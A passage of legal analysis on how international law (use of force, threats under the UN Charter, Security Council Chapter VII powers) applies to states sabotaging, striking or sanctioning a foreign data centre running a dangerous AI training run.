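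The line between the last two kinds of cyber operation is uncertain. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is the usual example of a cyber operation that may have been a use of force, but when Corn and Jensen wrote, no state had claimed that it was one. A strike on the data centre would clearly be a use of force. Even if the striking state meant to prevent an accident, the strike might be an armed attack that gives State A its own right of self-defence.

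Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that the threat is meant to make sabotage unnecessary. But the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as force itself. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a declared readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if the force itself would be unlawful. A public policy of bombing data centres could therefore break the law even if it were never carried out. A lawful version of the proposal would have to threaten export controls or lawful countermeasures instead.

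### What could the Security Council authorise?

The UN Security Council could do much more than State B can do alone. It can act under Chapter VII of the Charter if it finds a threat to the peace, even without an armed attack or a breach of the no-harm principle. It could then order State A to suspend the run, as it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment in 2006, and to admit inspectors. If State A refused, the Council could impose sanctions. If it thought those measures inadequate, it could authorise states to use force against the data centre. Any of the five permanent members could veto such a resolution, including one hosting the run.
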